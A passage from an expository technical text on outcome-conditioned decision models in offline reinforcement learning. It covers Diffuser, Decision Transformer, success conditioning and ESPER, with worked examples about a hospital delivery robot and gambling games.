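A plan is likely under $\tilde p$ if it resembles the recorded trajectories and does well on $h$. There are two main ways to supply $h$. For rewards, a second network $\mathcal{J}$ learns to predict the return of a partly noisy trajectory, and at each denoising step the program moves the plan slightly in the direction that raises this prediction. For a destination, the program overwrites the first column with the current state and the last column with the desired state after every denoising step, and the model fills in the rest. This requires neither a second network nor training Diffuser to respond to a goal label.

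Mazes provide the best evidence that this goal can be replaced. With a fixed destination, Diffuser averaged 119.5, where 100 matches a reference expert. When Janner and colleagues moved the destination at the start of every episode, the same network averaged 129.4. Implicit Q-learning, a method based on value functions, dropped from 47.0 to 16.9, even though Janner and colleagues had adapted it to multiple goals with relabelled data. Diffuser therefore comes close to passing the test of independence for destinations in a maze, since changing the goal did not reduce its performance. The task was favourable because the training data already consisted of trips between randomly chosen places.

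A more demanding block-stacking experiment tested one trained model on three tasks, changing only $h$ between them: building any tower, building a tower in a specified order, and rearranging blocks to match a given layout. The model scored 58.7, 45.6 and 58.9 out of 100, respectively. Two value-based methods scored zero on the last two tasks.

Diffuser's goal is easier to separate from the model than its planning is. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict outcomes for a conventional planner, the combination did no better than random. What Diffuser had learned about the environment was useful only when it generated the plans itself. On locomotion, Diffuser averaged 77.5, slightly below Trajectory Transformer.

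### Putting the request back inside

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which removed the separate guide. The model generates a plan with a label $y$ as input, which can be a return, a constraint or a skill. The plan contains only states, so a second network, an *inverse dynamics model*, predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one.

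The network sometimes ignores an input, as earlier work on return-conditioned policies had found. Decision Diffuser counters this by learning to predict with and without the label. In training, the program blanks out the label a quarter of the time. When generating a plan, it combines the two noise predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + \omega\big[\epsilon(x,y) - \epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big]$$

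The bracketed term is the difference the label makes. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger value exaggerates the label's effect. Ajay and colleagues used values between 1.2 and 1.8. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and requested a return of 1, which gave a locomotion average of 81.8. Like the Decision Transformer benchmarks, this tests only a high requested return.

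Ajay and colleagues also tested other labels. They trained the model on demonstrations that each satisfied one block-stacking constraint, then conditioned it on several constraints at once by adding each one's effect on the noise prediction. It succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for single constraints. They combined two gaits of a four-legged robot the same way, and the robot switched between them within a run.

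But when they added the two gait labels together and gave the network the sum as a single input, it failed to produce any gait, because no such label had occurred in training. The input worked only for labels like those in the training data, so the flexibility came from the arithmetic done outside the network.

### Where this line stands

In the largest comparison so far, *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models and compared three ways of getting good plans: steering generation with a guide, conditioning it on a desired return, and generating plans with no goal, then choosing the best with a critic. The third method, which keeps the goal out of the generating model, did best overall. Conditioning did slightly better only in the Kitchen tasks, where most of the data were far from optimal and a model given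 no goal would rarely generate good plans.

Lu and colleagues suggest that return conditioning struggles because the target return stays fixed during a task, with no simple way to update it as the return that is still possible changes. On AntMaze, the task with the four-legged robot, they list a score of 3.0 for Decision Diffuser and 83.2 for their own planner.

The diffusion planner is similar in design to Trajectory Transformer. It samples plausible futures with a diffusion model, instead of predicting them token by token with a transformer, and ranks them with a critic trained on recorded returns. As in Trajectory Transformer, the goal is applied through the ranking. The planner performed worse than simpler diffusion policies on locomotion, where planning far ahead matters less.

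*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) tries to fix a weakness in ranking whole plans. A plan with a high return describes one way events could go, and its return is not the average result of taking its first action. Several actions may also lead to the planned next state, and an ordinary inverse dynamics model chooses among them by how often they appear in the data. *DPDP* keeps the planned next state but weights the actions by a policy learned from a Q-function. This improved the base planner's average on locomotion and in two kinds of maze. It also makes the goal harder to replace, since a new reward would require retraining the Q-function and the policy as well as changing the plan.

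Robotics researchers now build similar designs from large video models. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, in which a video model generates the next few camera frames and an inverse dynamics model converts them into movements, much as in Decision Diffuser. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) is closer to Trajectory Transformer because a single video model predicts a short series of actions, then the resulting camera images, then the value of the state the actions lead to. The model learns these values from recorded outcomes.

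The Cosmos robot follows a written instruction. It can act on its first prediction, or it can plan by generating several candidate actions, predicting their results and choosing the one with the highest value. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks with a two-armed robot, but took about five seconds for each series of actions. The model first needed further training on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, because successful demonstrations had taught it little about what goes wrong.

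### From outside the network to inside it

Unlike all of these, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) does not give the goal to its world model. An operator supplies an image of the desired result, and the planner samples sequences of robot actions, predicts where each would lead, and searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the image. The table orders the designs from this one to the one in which the goal is only an input to the network.

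| Design | Where the goal sits | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | In a distance between predicted and desired outcomes | A new image |
| Trajectory Transformer, seeking reward | In the rule that ranks predicted trajectories | A new rule, and new forecasts if the reward changes |
| Diffuser with a guide | In a separate function that steers generation | A new guide |
| Diffuser with a destination | In a fixed part of the plan | A new end state |
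| Decision Diffuser | In a label, which arithmetic outside the network amplifies | A label of a kind seen in training |
| Trajectory Transformer, reaching a state | In the first tokens of the sequence | A new end state |
| Decision Transformer | In the return-to-go tokens | A new number |

Goals lower in the table are generally easier to give the model, but their effect depends more on what the training data paired with them. Goals higher in the table can be anything someone can score, as long as the model predicts the features used to compute the score.

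Even with an external goal, an agent may not consider actions outside its recorded data. Trajectory Transformer and Diffuser both draw their plans from a model of recorded behaviour, so they mostly use the goal to choose among behaviours that the data make plausible. If nobody in the hospital log used the loading dock, neither is likely to propose it, whatever goal the operator sets. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* starts from random actions and could propose the dock, but it would have to rely on a prediction about a door that no robot has opened.

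## What conditioning on an outcome computes

Given unlimited data and enough capacity to fit it perfectly, a return-conditioned network with discrete actions minimizes its training loss when it outputs the true frequency of each action in the data for each state and return. This ideal model doesn't depend on the network's architecture, and a larger network or more data from the same source won't fix any errors it makes.

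### Bayes' rule and the hospital log

Brandfonbrener and colleagues write the ideal policy using Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The numerator is the probability that the return from $s$ onward is $g$ after taking $a$, and the denominator is the same probability averaged over the policy's actions in $s$. Conditioning on $g$ makes an action more likely than it was in the log if $g$ followed it more often than average.

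Suppose the courtyard is closed and the staff make 100 new trips. Five go up the ramp, which always takes nine minutes and returns 11. The other 95 take the corridor. Of these, 76 take eight minutes and return 12, and 19 lose a minute on the way and return 11. For a target of 11, the formula gives the ramp a probability of

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{0.24} \approx 0.21$$

and the corridor gets the remaining 0.79.

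These figures describe what the staff usually did when a trip returned 11. An operator who enters 11 wants to know what would make the next trip return 11. The ramp is the obvious choice because it returned 11 every time, while the corridor did so on one trip in five.

Whether this matters depends on why 19 corridor trips lost a minute. If the drivers dawdled, the robot will imitate them, because it still has its target in the corridor and the formula applies again at every step. But if a crowd delayed them, the robot can't reproduce the delay. It will then get 11 on all of its ramp trips but only a fifth of its corridor trips, or 37% of trips overall. That is better than the staff's 24% but far below the 100% it would get by always taking the ramp.

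The subscript $\beta$ in $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ causes another difficulty, because the formula scores each action by what happened when the staff also made all the later choices. Suppose 40 of 100 trips try a shortcut through the kitchen and only two, both with skilled drivers, get through, while 30 of the 60 corridor trips arrive. A robot asked to arrive enters the kitchen 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time, compared with the staff's 40%. Yet once inside, it would steer as the two skilled drivers did and get through. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this "predictor-policy incoherence". It can arise when the data mix a few trajectories from an excellent policy with many from a poor one. The model then correctly predicts that success is less likely after an action the best policy would take.

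### Actions as evidence

So far, the robot has had access to everything the staff saw. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the recorded experts had information that the model lacks.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A sequence model is trained on the expert's choices and their results, without the prize's location as an input. It correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

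Now the model has to choose a box itself. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. If it picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is one half, because the prize was there every time the expert opened box 1 in its data. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

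The mistake lies in a single term. Let $z$ be the box that holds the prize and $a$ the box that is opened. Ordinary *conditioning* gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_z P(z \mid a)\,P(\text{prize} \mid a, z)$$

which is correct when the expert chose $a$. *Intervening*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, means setting the action from outside, so that it carries no information about what came before it:

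$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{prize} \mid a, z)$$

The first expression equals 1 and the second equals one half.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to return-conditioned and goal-conditioned models. Choosing a goal is also an action by the agent or its operator, but the model treats the goal as an observed fact and infers hidden variables from it. Suppose that one of the hospital's two courtyard doors is locked each day, at random, and that the staff read a notice identifying the locked door. Every trip in the log returns 15. If the robot can't read the notice, it can't infer from a target of 15 which door is open today, and it will choose the locked one half the time. Logging more trips by the same staff wouldn't help. A Q-function fitted to this log would also be wrong, since every logged trip through either door returned 15, so the problem isn't limited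 to return conditioning.

Over many steps, the delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that conditioned on its own past choices settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. It had treated its early choices as if an expert had made them, and so as evidence that machine 3 was the best. When the model treated its past choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. These six short runs are only an illustration, but the mathematics behind them is general.

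Decision Transformer's input also includes its own past actions, which may help it identify the recorded policy it is following. If the recorded policies acted on hidden information, the same history can lead the model to a false inference.

The problem can be fixed if the expert is available during training. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done there, and the model learns from the expert's answer while continuing from its own action. A fixed log can't provide those answers. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a log containing every possible sequence would not solve the problem, because the hidden information influenced which actions went with which outcomes. They describe learning from such a log as an open problem.

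Many tasks do not have this problem. If the observations reveal whatever the expert knew, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For example, the delusion about the doors does not arise if the robot's camera shows the notice. The simulated running tasks also seem fairly safe, since the state includes the joint positions and speeds that the recorded policy used.

### When the request is met

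If nothing relevant is hidden and the environment is deterministic, an ideal return-conditioned model achieves exactly the requested return, provided that the log contains a trajectory with that return from the same starting state.

The reason is a cancellation. In a deterministic world, action $a_1$ leads to a known reward $r_1$ and a known next state $s_2$. The chance of a total of $g$ after $a_1$ is therefore the chance of getting $g - r_1$ from $s_2$. That quantity is the numerator of the fraction at the first step and the denominator at the second, so it cancels when the probabilities of successive actions are multiplied together. After all $H$ steps, what remains is

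$$P_\pi(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\prod_{t=1}^{H}\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(g \mid s_1)}$$

for every sequence of actions whose return is $g$, and zero for every other sequence. It is as if the robot picked a trip at random from those in the log that returned $g$ and repeated it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extend this to worlds that are almost deterministic. Their theorem covers episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $H$. It makes three assumptions:

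1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. *Near-determinism.* After any action in any state, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. *Consistent targets.* The target falls by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

Under these assumptions, the average achieved return falls short of the average target by at most

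$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In the terms of this reference, the theorem is about calibration, although it only limits how far the result can fall below the request.

For episodes of 10 steps, a target that one recorded episode in ten achieves, and a 1% chance of an accident at each step, the bound is $0.01 \times 12 \times 100 = 12$. The highest possible return is 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If accidents happen once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.12 and the guarantee is strong.

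A 1% accident rate per step can destroy the guarantee because, over 10 steps, nearly one episode in ten contains an accident, and only one in ten has the target return. Accidents could therefore account for almost every episode the model imitates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that in some problems the shortfall is about as large as the bound, though in many it will be smaller. The next section describes cases where chance causes this kind of shortfall.

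The dependence on $\alpha$ is a problem for anyone who wants high returns, because the best returns in a log are usually rare. To keep the shortfall below 1 in the example above, accidents must occur in fewer than one in 1,200 steps. If only one episode in a hundred has the target return, accidents must occur in fewer than one in 10,200. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The hospital robot may do something sensible when asked for 17, a return that only the untried loading dock could provide, but we can't predict what it will do from the formula or the theorem. Whether it passes the test of reach would depend on how the network extrapolates.

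Even in a deterministic world, getting the best policy requires conditioning on the best possible return, so someone has to know that return. Dynamic programming requires neither this knowledge nor a nearly deterministic world. Its guarantees depend instead on assumptions about whether the chosen network can represent the necessary value functions, and these assumptions are harder to interpret.

In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study how suddenly the guarantee fails as chance enters the environment. Their agents repeatedly gather new data, relabel it and train again. They prove that after any finite number of rounds, the agent's success at reaching its goals changes continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random, so a little noise does little harm. This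 continuity may fail around environments that already involve chance. In one of their examples, success jumps even though the transition probabilities change only gradually. These results concern small, discrete environments with no errors from limited data or imperfect networks.

### A cautious improvement

Brandfonbrener and colleagues study when conditioning finds the best policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) examines what conditioning optimises when it doesn't find that policy. In *success conditioning*, each episode either succeeds or fails, and the new policy imitates the actions from the successful episodes. Return conditioning fits this description if success means "the return was exactly $g$" and the state records the reward so far.

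Let $V(s)$ be the behaviour policy's chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its chance of success after taking action $a$ there. The difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the action's advantage. Bayes' rule then gives the new policy as

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state.

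- *Relative advantage* is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by $V(s)$. It measures the proportional gain from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose the rest.
- *Policy change* is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, $\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$. It is large when the new policy multiplies the probability of some action many times over.
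- *Action-influence* is the variance of $Q(s,a)$ over the behaviour policy's actions, divided by $V(s)^2$. It measures how much the old policy's random choice of action affected its chance of success.

The proof starts from the formula for $\pi_+$, which gives $\pi_+/\beta - 1 = A/V$. Squaring both sides and averaging over the behaviour policy's actions gives policy change on the left and action-influence on the right. Relative advantage is the average of $A$ under the new policy, divided by $V$. Because $A$ averages to zero under the behaviour policy, its average under the new policy equals the behaviour policy's average of $A^2/V$. Dividing by $V$ gives the same value as before.

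Russo's main result places success conditioning in a familiar family of algorithms. A *trust-region* method looks for the policy with the greatest estimated improvement, but limits how far it may move from the old one, because the estimates become unreliable when behaviour changes a lot. Success conditioning exactly solves

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)A(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \beta\big) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s)$$

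where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ in an episode, $d^+(s)$ is the same number for successful episodes, and $I(s)$ is the action-influence. In well-known trust-region algorithms such as TRPO, the user chooses the limit. Here it comes from the data. If the staff always steer the same way at some junction, the action-influence there is zero, and no target return will change how an ideal model steers.

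Russo's example of a weak update has a single choice between two arms, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The behaviour policy pulls each equally often and succeeds 50% of the time. After conditioning on success, the probabilities of pulling the arms become 0.495 and 0.505, because those are their shares of the successes. The new success rate is

$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$$

Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one round closes 1% of the gap. All three of Russo's quantities equal 0.0001. With enough data, anyone who compared the two success rates would switch to the better arm at once.

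The effect is much larger for the choice between ramp and corridor. With a target of 11 and a crowd in the corridor, the chance of success is 1 by the ramp and 0.2 by the corridor, and the action-influence is 0.53. Conditioning raises the success rate from 24% to 37%, a relative increase of 53%. The operator enters the target the same way in both cases, but the size of its effect depends on how much the recorded choices mattered to the outcome.

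Exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success, however random the environment is, but this guarantee covers only the event that the model conditions on. A model conditioned on a return of exactly 15 is at least as likely as the staff to get exactly 15, but its average return may be lower than theirs. Russo describes a way to prevent this, which scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each trip a "success" with probability equal to its scaled return, so a trip at 0.7 is a success 70% of the time. Conditioning on that label cannot lower the average return, but the label is no longer a target that an operator can set.

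Conditioning also limits how often the new policy takes rare actions. Since $Q$ cannot exceed 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V(s)$. If half of all trips succeed and the staff tried the loading dock on one trip in a hundred, the robot will try it on at most two in a hundred, even if the dock works every time.

Russo suggests comparing a trained model's action probabilities before and after conditioning as a diagnostic. This requires no new trials, and if the probabilities barely differ, conditioning has achieved little. The amount of policy change equals the improvement exactly only for the ideal policy, so a badly fitted network could change a great deal without improving.

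### Mixed goals and repeated rounds

The guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour policy as a whole, which is a weak baseline if the data came from people pursuing different goals. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) splits outcome conditioning into two steps. The first averages the actions people took in a state, regardless of their goals, and the second reweights those actions by how often they led to the requested outcome. The reweighting always helps, but it may not make up for the loss from averaging.

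For instance, suppose that turning left at a junction gets a parcel to the pharmacy 60% of the time and turning right does so 40% of the time. Drivers bound for the pharmacy turn left on nine trips in ten, so they succeed 58% of the time. An equal number of drivers bound for the laundry turn right on nine trips in ten, so the pooled log has as many left turns as right turns. A model trained on this log and conditioned on reaching the pharmacy will turn left 60% of the time and succeed 52% of the time, which is better than the log's overall rate of 50% but worse than the pharmacy drivers' 58%.

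In Eysenbach and colleagues' two-task example, the conditioned policies did about 13% worse than the policies that supplied the data. They also prove that performance can fall further each time the procedure is repeated. The averaging does not cause this loss if the tasks call for similar actions, or if people doing different tasks never visit the same states. A model given the recent history may also be able to distinguish the two groups of drivers if they drove differently before the junction.

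Repeating success conditioning with a single goal improves the policy. Russo left open whether this finds the best policy, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that it does for a broad class of problems. The process approaches the best policy that uses only actions to which the original policy gave some probability, because repetition cannot raise an action's probability from zero.

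For a single choice, the probability of an action after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\beta(a)\,Q(a)^k$. By this formula, Russo's two-armed example needs 55 rounds to close half the gap and 148 to close 90% of it. In the choice between ramp and corridor, the robot takes the ramp 97% of the time after only four rounds. For a sequence of decisions, Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of the desired precision, with an exponent that can be very large. Value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, needs a number of rounds that grows only with its logarithm. The bound describes the worst case, and ordinary problems may converge faster. Brun and Sun also consider the slowness partly an advantage, because large changes in behaviour can make learning unstable.

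Each round needs the success rates of the newest policy, and measuring them normally requires new trials. Decision Transformer learns from a fixed log, and Štrupl and colleagues note that it amounts to essentially one round.

### Control as inference

An older line of work also turns decisions into conditional probabilities but doesn't start from anyone's recorded behaviour. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews this approach, known as *control as inference*. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each time step, meaning roughly "this step was optimal", whose probability of being "yes" is $\exp(r)$ for a reward $r$ that is never positive. Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives

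$$P(\tau \mid \text{all optimal}) \propto P(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

where $P(\tau)$ contains only the probabilities of the environment's transitions. All actions start out equally likely.

In a deterministic world, a trip that returns 15 is therefore $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as one that returns 12. The fact that the hospital's staff took the corridor twice as often as the courtyard doesn't affect this ratio. A higher return always counts for more, whereas a return-conditioned model given a target of 12 treats 15 as a miss. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant makes the best trip far more likely than any other, and inference becomes ordinary planning. This approach requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, or being able to learn it by trying them.

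Chance causes trouble here as well. If the environment is random, conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of its transitions as well as those of the actions, as if the agent could choose its luck. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

in which one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. Compare a certain return of −5 with a gamble that gives 0 once in a hundred times and −10 otherwise. The gamble averages −9.9, but this formula values it at about −4.6 and prefers it.

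Levine corrects the misplaced optimism by optimising the policy with the environment's probabilities held fixed, instead of conditioning on the outcome. The logarithm and exponential then disappear from the formula, leaving the ordinary expected value of the next state. Dynamic programming can then find the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

### Whose habits decide the rest

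Levine mentions that if some actions start out more likely than others, one can move that preference into the reward. The same step makes it clear how the staff's habits enter a return-conditioned model. In a deterministic world, taking the logarithm of the model's probability for a trip that meets the target gives

$$\log P(\tau \mid g) = \sum_t \log \beta(a_t \mid s_t) + \text{constant}$$

Conditioning on the target return rules out every trip with a different return. Among the remaining trips, the model gives more probability to what the staff tended to do, as if it were also rewarded for driving like them. The operator can change the target but not this bias toward the staff's habits.

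Suppose the drivers who got a return of 11 in the corridor did so by dawdling. A second hospital has an identical building, but its staff take the ramp on 95 of every 100 trips and the corridor on the other five, dawdling on one of them. For a target of 11, the first hospital's robot takes the ramp 21% of the time and the second's takes it 99% of the time. Both robots get 11 on every trip, but the difference in route matters if the ramp passes a ward where patients are asleep.

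Both robots satisfy the earlier definition of a goal slot, but only for a narrow set of goals and in a deterministic environment where nothing relevant is hidden. Each achieves every return in its log exactly, which is all that a target return, read naturally, requires. A factored agent also depends on its data, but mainly for its beliefs about what actions do. If such an agent learned the same facts about the building from both hospitals' logs, it would choose the same routes in both, given the same objective and search. A return-conditioned model gets from its log both the facts and the preferences that the target leaves open, so to change those preferences, the hospital would have to change the log and retrain the model.

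## Why asking for a high return fails when outcomes depend on chance

A return-conditioned model learns what to do for a given target from the episodes that ended with that return, and some of those episodes ended that way by luck. When the model copies their actions, chance may produce a different return. The hospital robot, for example, missed a target of 11 on most trips because no crowd delayed it in the corridor. In other cases, copying lucky episodes leads the agent to choose actions that lose heavily on average.

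### A game with a safe option

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a game that lasts one move. The player has three actions:

| Action | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | Always 1 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, with equal chances | −2.5 |
| Large gamble | Positive or negative, but never exactly 1 | −5 |

The data come from a player who chooses at random. In 300 plays, this player takes each action about 100 times. All 100 safe plays return 1, and so do the 50 small gambles that won. A model asked for a return of 1 imitates those 150 plays, so it plays safe two-thirds of the time and takes the small gamble one-third of the time. Its average return is

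$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although an action that always pays 1 was available.

More data doesn't help, because in 300 million plays the winning gambles would still make up a third of the plays that returned 1. The log's evidence against the small gamble is the 50 plays that lost, but those are labeled −6, so they affect only what the model does when someone asks for −6.

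Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game and tried different target returns. Its best average return was −0.02. The random player averages about −2.2, so conditioning on a return of 1 greatly improves on the data. It also raises the chance of getting exactly 1 from 50% to 83%. But asking for 1 still fails, because one play in six ends in a loss of 6.

This problem mostly did not show up in the 2021 benchmarks. Paster and colleagues point out that the simulated running tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so an agent can do well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Driving and conversation are different because other people's behaviour is partly unpredictable.

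### Trying a different target

Sometimes a better choice of target solves the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always yields slightly less than 1 and one that occasionally yields 1. Suppose the first always yields 0.9, the second yields 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, and the log contains both equally often. If the operator enters 1, the highest return in the log, the agent always chooses the second action and averages 0.1, whereas if the operator enters 0.9, it always chooses the first action.

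The loss can be much larger. In an example from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), one action always returns 10 and another returns 100 once in a hundred tries. Asking for 100 leads to the second action, which returns an average of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that a high target favours actions whose best outcomes are very good, which may not be the actions with the best average.

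Choosing the right target requires knowing the best average that any action can achieve, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out. Even that knowledge isn't always enough. In another case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy rarely takes the better action. With one set of numbers, 100 plays look like this:

| | Times taken | Returned 1 | Returned 0 |
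|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Worse action | 90 | 9 | 81 |

No target return makes the model reliably choose the better action. Each action produced nine of the 18 plays that returned 1, so a model asked for 1 chooses between them evenly and averages 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 is worse, because the model then takes the better action only once in 82 plays. Asking for 0.9, the better action's average, doesn't work either, because no single play returned 0.9 and the ideal model is undefined for that target.

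### Which requests a model can meet

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when this kind of imitation is reliable. Let $I(\tau)$ be the label attached to a trajectory $\tau$, such as its return or its final state, and let $z$ be the label that the operator requests. They call a request *consistently achievable* if the model meets it every time, and not merely on average. Suppose that the model has memory and exactly matches the recorded frequency of each action, given the label and everything that has happened so far. Then a request $z$ that occurs in the data is consistently achievable if and only if

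$$P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

at every step. The left side is the probability of the next state, given the history. The right side is the same probability among episodes that ended with the label $z$. The two are equal when learning that an episode reached $z$ tells nothing extra about how its chance events turned out.

The small gamble breaks this condition. If the payoff counts as the next state, the gamble has a one-half probability of winning, but that probability is 1 among the plays that returned 1, because every small gamble in that group won.

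The proof compares the trajectories the model produces when asked for $z$ with the recorded trajectories labeled $z$. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The action probabilities are the same in both sets, because the model copies them. The transition probabilities may differ, because the environment's transitions don't depend on the request, while the recorded trajectories were selected for reaching $z$. If the condition holds, the transition probabilities are also the same, so the model produces trajectories with the same distribution as the recorded ones, all of which reached $z$. Conversely, if the model always reaches $z$, conditioning its trajectories on reaching $z$ changes nothing, so the two sets of transition probabilities must agree.

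In a deterministic environment, the history determines the next state, so the condition holds for every return in the log, consistent with the exact result in the previous section. In a stochastic environment, the condition usually fails for returns and final states because both depend partly on luck. A request can still be feasible when the condition fails. In the gambling game, for example, any player can get 1 every time by playing safe, but a model that imitates the plays labelled 1 can't do so reliably.

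The theorem requires models to have memory because Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier draft, which covered models that take only the current state as input. In the counterexample, an agent chooses left or right twice, and the second situation looks the same whichever way it went first. One label covers the episodes in which both choices are the same. Nothing here is random, but a model without memory has no record of its first choice, so when given that label it makes matching choices only half the time. Paster and colleagues revised the theorem, though they report that models without memory worked well in practice.

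### ESPER: replacing returns with averages

If the model fails because its label depends on luck, one remedy is to find a label that doesn't. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), does this in three stages.

1. *Cluster the trajectories.* A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster $I$. Two further networks receive the cluster as an input. One predicts the agent's actions and the other predicts the next state. The clustering network learns to make the first prediction easy and the second hard, by minimising

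$$-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,I)$$

2. *Average the returns.* Another network learns the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. *Imitate.* An ordinary Decision Transformer trains on the same log, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the first stage, the clustering network and the network that predicts the next state train at the same time, against each other. If the clusters separated lucky episodes from unlucky ones, the prediction network would learn to use them to predict how chance events turned out, and training would then change the clusters. Putting every trajectory into one cluster would also hide all information about luck, but the action term prevents this by rewarding clusters that distinguish different behaviour.

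In the gambling game, the ideal result is one cluster for each action, with the labels 1, −2.5 and −5. The 50 lucky gambles no longer have the label 1, so a model given a target of 1 always chooses the safe action. The same change also solves the problem where no target worked, because its two actions now have the labels 0.9 and 0.1.

ESPER would also help in the hospital, where the ramp always returned 11 and the corridor, with its occasional crowds, averaged 11.8. With those averages as labels, a robot asked for 11 takes the ramp every time and gets 11 on every trip instead of 37% of them. ESPER aims to average over only what the driver couldn't control. If the slow corridor drivers had dawdled rather than met crowds, their actions would have differed from the other drivers', and ESPER could have put them in a separate cluster.

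The target is now an average return. Setting it to 11.8 requests behaviour that averages 11.8, although no trip returns exactly that. The available settings are the average returns of the behaviours in the log, so no cluster matches a request for 12.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling game and two larger tasks. In one, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly but has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one that always dropped its pieces in that column. A win by either player has a return of 1. The other task is a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The scores below are average returns with the best target for each method, and no policy could average more than 1.

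| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning solves the gambling game without special treatment because a Q-function already estimates an average over chance outcomes. In Connect Four, return conditioning's score depends a lot on the network. It was 0.24 with a small network without memory and 0.80 with the transformer, while ESPER scored 0.99 with either.

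In the game 2048, training on all five million logged steps instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning, which is what the theory predicts. ESPER did come closer to its targets with more data, and an operator could set its success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The averages it learned matched the performance of the policies that produced the data. This suggests that the improved input still selects among recorded ways of playing, but by how good they are rather than how lucky they were.

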